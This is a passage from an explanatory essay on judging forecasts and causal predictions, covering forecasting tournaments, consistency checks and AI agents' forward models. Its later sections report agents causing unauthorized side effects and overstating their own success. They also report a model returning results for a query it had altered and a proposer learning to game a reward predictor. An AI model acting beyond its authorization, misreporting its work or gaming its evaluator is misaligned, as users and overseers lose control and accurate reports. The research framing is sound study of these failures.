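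The two teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies by expected lives saved in 2020 in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both teams expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 according to the pooled forecasts. A $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last.

The forecasts of deaths could be checked against what happened. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecast was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The 2020 error was roughly twice the number of deaths that forecasters expected the best bundle to prevent. But the error may not affect the ranking of the policies. If each policy prevents a fixed share of deaths, a forecast that is too low understates the number each would prevent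 by the same proportion, so their order stays the same.

Later research also found that contact tracing and limits on gatherings of more than 50 people did comparatively little. But several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked first among single policies. Karger and colleagues point out that the version the forecasters considered was stricter than most real orders. The later studies also compare places that chose different policies, so confounding may affect them too. The teams' agreement can't establish that their ranking was right, because both teams had read the same published models and news. The nine adjustment methods that Imbens and Xu ran on the job-training data gave similar estimates for a similar reason, and those estimates shared an error.

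### The extinction tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could earn money for persuasive arguments, for predicting smaller disasters that might come before extinction, and for predicting other people's forecasts, which is called reciprocal scoring.

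The median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert with 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts, and that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Reciprocal scoring penalizes that mistake, even though being wrong about other people's opinions isn't evidence that someone is wrong about AI.

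By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These are some of the results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*:

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
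| Average chance given to the AI progress that occurred, four benchmarks | 9.7% | 24.6% | |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| CO₂ captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Both groups underestimated AI and overestimated green technology, so their agreement about the direction was misleading on these questions. Scoring by agreement would also have ranked a better forecast below a worse one. Suppose a superforecaster had given the Olympiad result a 50% chance. That forecast has a squared error of 0.25 when scored on the outcome, compared with 0.95 for one that matched the group's median of 2.3%. When scored against the median, the 50% forecast has an error of 0.23 and the other has none.

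The median is a sensible target on most questions. Across all 38 questions, it was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, though no more accurate than extending past trends. But the tournament's results can't show which group to believe about extinction, because superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-term risks.

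Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts also underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, which its AI agents had found. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people expected, but models reached 94% by September.

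These failures are less independent than they look, because a single mistake about the pace of AI would produce all of them. Most forecasters also agreed that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, which Todd counts as correct. Agreement among skilled people is evidence, but it is weakest when something new makes their shared experience a poor guide, and extinction is an extreme case of this.

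### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to make the target better informed than the people it judges. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the truth, because the person who made it has seen everybody else's. If the previous forecast was q₀, the new one is q and the final one is r, a forecaster earns

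r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Suppose Anna moves the forecast from 50% to 80%. She earns 0.33 if the market closes at 90% and loses 0.50 if it closes at 30%. If everyone repeats 50%, both logarithms are zero and nobody earns anything. Empty agreement therefore pays less than honest work, whereas before it paid Anna and Bob $10 each.

Anna might still try to influence the final forecast. A late forecaster can gain by exaggerating, because the next person treats the exaggeration as evidence, and two confident forecasts that roughly match pay more than two unsure ones that match exactly. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last few forecasters a flat fee and score only the earlier ones, whose influence will be diluted by later evidence. If everyone's evidence is right 80% of the time, their formula guarantees that Anna's belief and the final forecast she expects will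 differ by less than one percentage point once 21 later forecasters have added evidence.

The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and have evidence whose errors are independent. Even then, they could all report the same number regardless of their evidence, because no one gains by being the only one to deviate. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the design on people. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organizers paid traders at the closing prices because the replications took too long. The market was right about 75% of the findings, but the traders had expected to be paid based on the replication results, so its success is not evidence that a market can work without such results.

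### Catching a forecaster in a contradiction

A sponsor with only one forecaster can check whether that forecaster's answers contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this for AI systems whose answers people can't verify. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would improve and later get worse, which a record can't do.

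Conditional forecasts allow a sharper check. Let A be "the government adopts a mask mandate" and B "deaths fall by December". Suppose a model gives A a 50% chance, B a 60% chance if A happens, and "A and B" a 40% chance. The first two numbers imply 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% for the third. If the model were willing to bet at its own odds, someone could make these three bets against it, with results in cents:

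| Bet | A and B | A without B | No A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a $1 ticket on "A and B" for 40 cents | −60 | +40 | +40 |
| Buy a $1 ticket on B for 60 cents, refunded if A doesn't happen | +40 | −60 | 0 |
| Buy six-tenths of a $1 ticket on A for 30 cents | +30 | +30 | −30 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The bettor gains 10 cents whatever happens. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used the size of such a guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. They ran ten kinds of check on language models from 2024. They then compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) on questions that had since resolved.

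The check in the table predicted accuracy best. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For comparison, models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Other checks did badly. One tested whether a model's chances for an event and its opposite added up to 100%, and its correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations (from ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions) and comes from a small number of models.

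Paleka and colleagues then adjusted one model's forecasts to make them consistent. The model did better on the checks they had corrected for, but its accuracy didn't reliably improve. A model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that forecasting agents now respect basic rules of probability, so the checks may also be getting worse at separating good forecasters from bad ones.

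The check in the table works only when "if" means learning that something happened, so it can reject a correct prediction about an action. In the hospital example from the first section, half the patients took the drug and 48% of those recovered, so 24% of all patients both took it and recovered. But a forecaster who reads "if a patient takes the drug" as "if doctors give it to everyone" should answer 60%, which fails the check because 0.5 × 60% is 30%, not 24%.

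### When the forecasters are copies

If three forecasters with independent evidence are each right 80% of the time, and all answer yes to a question where yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the chance that they are right is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%. If the three are copies of one language model with the same evidence, the chance is still 80%. Copies can predict one another's answers almost perfectly, so they would do well under reciprocal scoring no matter how wrong they were. In a self-resolving market, 21 more copies would add no new evidence.

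Different models trained on much the same text fall somewhere in between. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred models provide about as much information as two independent ones. Researchers could estimate this correlation from resolved questions and use it to discount the models' agreement on unresolved ones, assuming the errors are equally correlated there. A larger group isn't necessarily more accurate, either. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which a team of the ten best AI forecasters nearly tied with professionals, while a team of all 274 did clearly worse, perhaps because weak forecasters diluted the strong ones.

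Adding people to the panel may not help much, because language models learn from what people write, so the two may make similar forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

Alexander also describes a way to check AI forecasts of cause and effect against observed outcomes. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using the strategy game *Freeciv* to observe what follows from each option. They can load a saved position, change one decision and play on as often as they like. They could use the same games to measure how often forecasters who agree about an untried option are right.

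## Software agents that predict the effects of their own actions

Researchers can replay a *Freeciv* position because the game is software, and engineers can save and restore many other programs in the same way. This often lets researchers check an AI agent's prediction of what its next command will do. In these agents, a language model works towards a goal by running commands, editing files or querying databases.

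The part of an agent that makes these predictions is called a forward model, or a world model. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, gives the example of an agent that reorganizes a database. The command is valid and does what the user asked, but it also removes a rule that other services depend on, and they fail a step or two later. To avoid this, the agent considers several candidate actions:

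1. The forward model predicts the next few steps after each action.
2. The planner drops any action that leads to a predicted unsafe state.
3. It takes the remaining action with the best predicted result.
4. If no action remains, it does nothing and defers the decision.

Suppose a disk is nearly full. The forward model predicts that deleting old logs would free 40 GB and deleting a backup folder would free 90 GB, and that neither would do any harm. The planner therefore deletes the backups. If the model doesn't account for a nightly job that reads that folder, a safety check based on the model's predictions won't stop the deletion. Choosing the action with the best predicted outcome also favours actions whose outcomes the model overestimates, as happened with the AI Clinician.

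### Running both branches

In software, an agent can try an action on a copy of the system first. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) defines when this works for agents that repair code. A sandbox, an isolated system for the agent to work in, is forkable if any sequence of actions is as likely to produce each result from a restored state as from the original. In a forkable sandbox, the agent can try one action, restore the saved state and try another.

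Copying the system gives engineers a second unit in the same state, so they are not limited to one pass through each causal mechanism. They can also restore the state twice and repeat the same action to test Holland's assumption that a unit behaves the same on two occasions.

Two actions with the same chance of success can still have different results. Suppose a program's tests pass half the time, whatever the agent does. If the agent tries two useless repairs once each, there is a one in four chance that the first passes and the second fails, which would make the first look like the solution. The agent could estimate from repeated runs how often each repair passes, but not how often one would pass when the other would have failed. Drug trials have the same limit.

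Researchers can observe what happens both with and without a change if they can restore a saved state and control the randomness. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a physics simulator that always produces the same events from the same random seed. The researchers save a state, restore it into two branches and change one thing in one branch, so any later difference must come from that change.

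The copy has to include everything that affects the result. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some agent frameworks restore the code files but not the running programs, whose memory also affects the result. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves files, running programs and the state of any remote services the agent has affected.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of look-ahead can help. The agent played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it away. At each step it suggested four actions. When it took the most common suggestion, it completed 56.9% of the games. When the team tried each suggestion in a copy of the game and a second network picked the most promising result, it completed 70.4%. Replacing the real results with a trained model's predictions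 gave 66.4%. The predictions were exact for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects, because earlier observations don't determine, for example, what is in an unopened cupboard.

### Where copying stops

Nobody can return a customer to the moment before an e-mail arrived to test a different action. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) branches conversations from a saved point, but it uses simulated users, whose replies are predictions of how real people would reply.

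Live markets have the same problem. A trading agent can replay yesterday's prices, but a large order would have changed those prices, and there is no record of how other traders would have responded. For physical systems, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) notes that the branches normally start from a digital representation, so they are only as accurate as that representation. It also warns that comparing branches doesn't by itself establish cause and effect. If one branch runs while a shared server is busy, for instance, the server's load may cause the difference between them.

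An agent can safely test an irreversible step on a copy, such as deleting a copied database to see what disappears, but it can't observe what customers would do if the real one were gone. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained on over 10 million recorded interactions to simulate seven kinds of software environment. It lists irreversible operations and companies' private systems among the cases where real execution is infeasible and a simulator is useful.

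An agent can safely preview some irreversible actions. For example, before deleting the records that match a query, it can run the query as a search. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict the matches without running the query. Its 300 queries combined documented pitfalls of MongoDB, a widely used database. One pitfall is a search for values "greater than null", where null means an empty value. This search looks as if it should match every record with a value, but it matches nothing.

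The four models predicted the exact set of matches for 70.1% to 92.1% of the queries. Three of the models had written the queries, and each mispredicted 10% to 31% of its own. Ordinary queries should be easier to predict, but these results show that a model can write a query without knowing what it will match.

When the models could run searches, three of them got at least 99.7% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 92.1%, partly because it sometimes changed the query before running it and so got the correct result for a different query. Chen and colleagues recommend running the original query and returning its result unchanged.

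### The withdrawn 36-fold result

Madapathi studied forward models in invented worlds with known equations, so the real effect of every action can be calculated. Each world is a structural causal model with 10 or 20 variables. An action sets a variable to a chosen value, and the effect spreads to other variables over the next few steps.

An earlier version of the study reported a large benefit from a model that learned a causal graph, a map of which variables affect which. The planner broke the safety rule in 0.5% of cases with this model and in 18.0% with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Madapathi has since withdrawn the claim because of two errors.

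Rerunning the experiment showed that the model had found no links in any run. Madapathi had scored the model's graph by counting missing and extra links, and had taken a score of 8 as a sign of accuracy. But the true graph had 8 links, so a graph with no links also scores 8.

The test also didn't require any knowledge of indirect effects. Every action directly set either the variable that had to stay safe or the one that measured success, so a model only had to know that setting a variable to 2 makes it 2. The Transformer failed because the unsafe values ran from 1.6 to 2.5, while the training data stopped at 1.5. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values into the training range, the Transformer's violations fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. A model that ignored the state of the world would have passed this test, so including one as a baseline could have exposed the problem. Koyun's test, which hides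 the treatment when forecasting trials, works in a similar way.

In the corrected study, most actions' targets affect the safety variable only indirectly, so the planner needs to predict how effects spread. The scores below run from 0, for a planner that knows the true equations, to 1, for one that assumes actions have no effect. If those two planners break the rule in 10% and 30% of cases, a third planner that breaks it in 15% scores 0.25.

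| World | Action | Model with a causal graph | Best model of another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables | Sets one variable | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables | Sets two variables | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables | Sets one variable | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 20 variables | Sets two variables | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. The advantage is clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. A model that has learned each variable's causes separately can combine them to predict the effect of a new combination. The model that learned this way also predicted the next three steps more accurately than the other models in all 396 comparisons.

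Even a model given the true graph scored 0.24 in the first row, so most of the remaining error came from noisy data and imperfectly learned equations. The graph helped only when it linked the variables that the actions changed. A version that had to construct its own variables scored 0.68 in the smaller worlds and 0.90 in the larger ones, worse than every other type of model. Madapathi's worlds also suit the causal model unusually well because their equations have the form it assumes. The study didn't test language models.

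### Why task success doesn't validate predictions

Researchers often judge a forward model by whether the agent completes more tasks. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether better predictions cause the improvement. They trained a small language model on ALFWorld by rewarding it for predicting what it would observe after each action. They rewarded a second version for matching a real observation from the wrong moment, and a third according to a simulated coin toss. The untrained model was the baseline.

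| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in a single attempt | Tasks completed at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Correct observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on wrong observations made the predictions much worse than no training, but it still raised single-attempt success by 23 percentage points, compared with 26 for training on correct observations. Much of the gain seems to come from better habits. In the untrained model, 63% of steps were actions that failed to run, and 25% repeated the same cycle of actions. Training on either correct or wrong observations reduced these figures to below 20% and 4%. The trained models also compared alternative actions more often.

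These agents chose from a list of possible actions. When they had to write the actions themselves, the one trained on wrong observations completed more tasks (14.5% versus 9.0%). In ScienceWorld, a game about science experiments, the gap in prediction accuracy was even wider (71.7% versus 10.1%). But every version completed less than 2% of tasks there in a single attempt, so that comparison is weak evidence of how predictions affect success.

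An agent can also benefit from wrong predictions when choosing an action. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) had the language model Qwen3.8-27B imagine the result of each candidate action in ALFWorld. This raised its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about the same as showing it the real results (88.8%), even though about two thirds of the objects it expected to find weren't there. Giving it a note of what it had last seen in each place produced two thirds of the gain. Imagining the results seems to have helped mainly by reminding the agent of what it already knew.

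The predictions looked much less useful when Chen and Chen tested single decisions whose best answer was known. Showing three models the real results raised their accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, but showing them their own predictions made almost no difference. Someone who looked only at completed games would have concluded that the predictions were as good as the real results.

Accurate predictions can still be useful. Gao and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed only the method of choosing between its suggestions. Using predicted results to choose produced most of the gain that using real results did. But researchers have to compare predictions with what happens to find out whether they are right.

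### Deciding whether the records are good enough

When an agent can't copy a system, it may still have records of past actions. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that uses such records to check an agent's proposed action. The program needs a causal graph that marks possible hidden confounders. It works out whether the action's effect could be determined from the records if the graph were right, and returns one of four verdicts.

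| Can the records reveal the effect? | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The effect is very likely beneficial and the cost is acceptable | Execute |
| Yes | Either condition fails | Reject |
| No | The action is reversible and the cost is acceptable | Experiment |
| No | Either condition fails | Abstain |

Suppose an agent wants to add an index to a database table. An index speeds up searches but can slow down writing. The outcome is the time saved, in milliseconds. According to the graph, only two things influence both the decision to add an index and the time saved: how often people search the table and how often they write to it. The records contain both, so CIVeX can adjust for them with a regression.

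The estimated saving is 3.10 milliseconds. CIVeX also calculates a lower bound of 2.85, using a method whose bound exceeds the true effect at most 5% of the time. The bound is above zero, and the cost of 0.05 is below the limit of 0.5, so the verdict is to execute. If the graph had marked a possible hidden confounder between the index and the time saved, CIVeX would have disregarded the estimate and recommended an experiment, provided the index could be removed again.

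Rovai proves that the chance of executing a harmful action is at most 5%, provided that the graph is right and the usual statistical conditions hold, including overlap. Suppose the index actually makes the database 1 millisecond slower, while faster disks save 5 milliseconds. Suppose also that, among tables with similar use, 90% of those with an index had moved to faster disks, compared with 8% of the rest. In the records, the index would then appear to save 0.82 × 5 − 1 = 3.1 milliseconds. If the graph left out the disks, CIVeX would approve the harmful index no matter how many records it had.

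The 5% is also a share of all proposed actions, not just the executed ones. If an agent proposes 900 harmful actions and 100 good ones, CIVeX might execute 45 harmful and 40 good ones. The 45 harmful actions are only 4.5% of the 1,000 proposed, so the guarantee holds even though more than half of the executed actions do harm.

In Rovai's main test, CIVeX executed no harmful actions in 1,890 invented cases. In 840 of them, a hidden confounder was strong enough to make harmful actions look good and good ones look harmful. A simpler check that ignored the graph executed a harmful action in 28% of these cases. CIVeX avoided this because the graph correctly marked the confounder. It never acted on the records alone, and every useful action it took followed a simulated experiment that worked perfectly. Where confounding was mild, the simpler check made no mistakes, while CIVeX missed about 40%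 of the useful actions.

Rovai also tested incorrect graphs, but only ones that wrongly marked recorded confounders as hidden, which makes CIVeX more cautious. The dangerous mistake is leaving out a confounder that exists, as in the disk example. Rovai also used infant-health data, but they can't be used to test this mistake because they contain no hidden confounder.

An agent can instead learn causes by experimenting. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write its beliefs as testable rules, such as "heating this compound above 80 °C breaks it down". Before each experiment, the agent decides which results would support the rule, which would count against it, and which would be too unclear to do either. The agent can use a rule in planning only after the rule has passed tests on separate occasions, and later failures can narrow or remove it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an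 older Anthropic model, this method raised success on ALFWorld from 42.5% to 66.4%. Given what Che and colleagues found, the tests a rule has passed are better evidence for it than the higher success rate.

### Side effects and overconfidence

An agent can complete a task and still do something nobody authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 e-mail, calendar and support-ticket tasks that were designed to tempt agents into mistakes such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The agents caused unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 38.8% of those with ambiguous instructions. The rate varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar shares of the tasks. The agents didn't have to predict side effects, so the test can't show whether they failed to foresee them or foresaw them and went ahead anyway.

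Agents also overestimate their own success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
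| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also did little to distinguish successes from failures. GPT's reviewer gave a success a higher estimate than a failure only 58% of the time. Estimates made before the work started did slightly better, at 62%, and the other two models showed the same pattern, though the differences could be due to chance. Seeing a plausible solution may make a reviewer less critical.

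Asking the reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident, but it lowered GPT's estimates about equally for good and bad work. A simple statistical correction, which lowers estimates according to past results, worked better. Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

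Newer models have replaced all three, but later studies also found overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence can help rank their actions but needs correction before it is used as a probability. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents on long, specialized tasks overestimated their scores on average, and that giving them more information made their estimates more accurate.

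### Predicting the results of AI experiments

AI agents now propose changes to how other AI models work. Researchers can test a change by running an experiment with and without it, but each run may take many hours of computing, so they want to predict which changes are worth trying.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 such experiments from nine research settings. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each change would help, then compared the predicted ranking with the measured one. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.51 across five settings. It rose to 0.77 when the model could read results from earlier experiments in the same setting.

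Results from other settings also helped, but they can mislead. A method that copies the results of similar experiments predicted that a variant of Muon, a training algorithm, would improve the model Nanochat, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Opus predicted the loss almost exactly without seeing any earlier results.

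*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict what a machine-learning program would print, including errors and scores. The model was right for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best larger model without this training. The new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on new tasks. An agent that uses MLE-World actually runs a program when the prediction is uncertain. It also runs any program whose predicted score is the best so far, which catches an overestimate before the agent relies on it.

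A predictor can become less accurate once an agent learns from it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose experiments and rewarded it according to the gains predicted by a second model, GPT-6 Sol. Early in training, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end it did so only 37% of the time, worse than guessing, because the first model had learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. Among the proposals for Nanochat, the share that included one harmful change rose from 30% to 79%.

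To fix this, the researchers ran some of the highest-rated proposals at intervals and showed the predictor the real results. With this feedback, it picked the better proposal 61% of the time at the end of training, and the share of proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%. Running randomly chosen proposals instead improved the models less. But testing only the highest-rated proposals can't show how many good ones the predictor has underrated, so researchers would also need to test a random sample of low-rated ones, as with the funder's rejected ideas.
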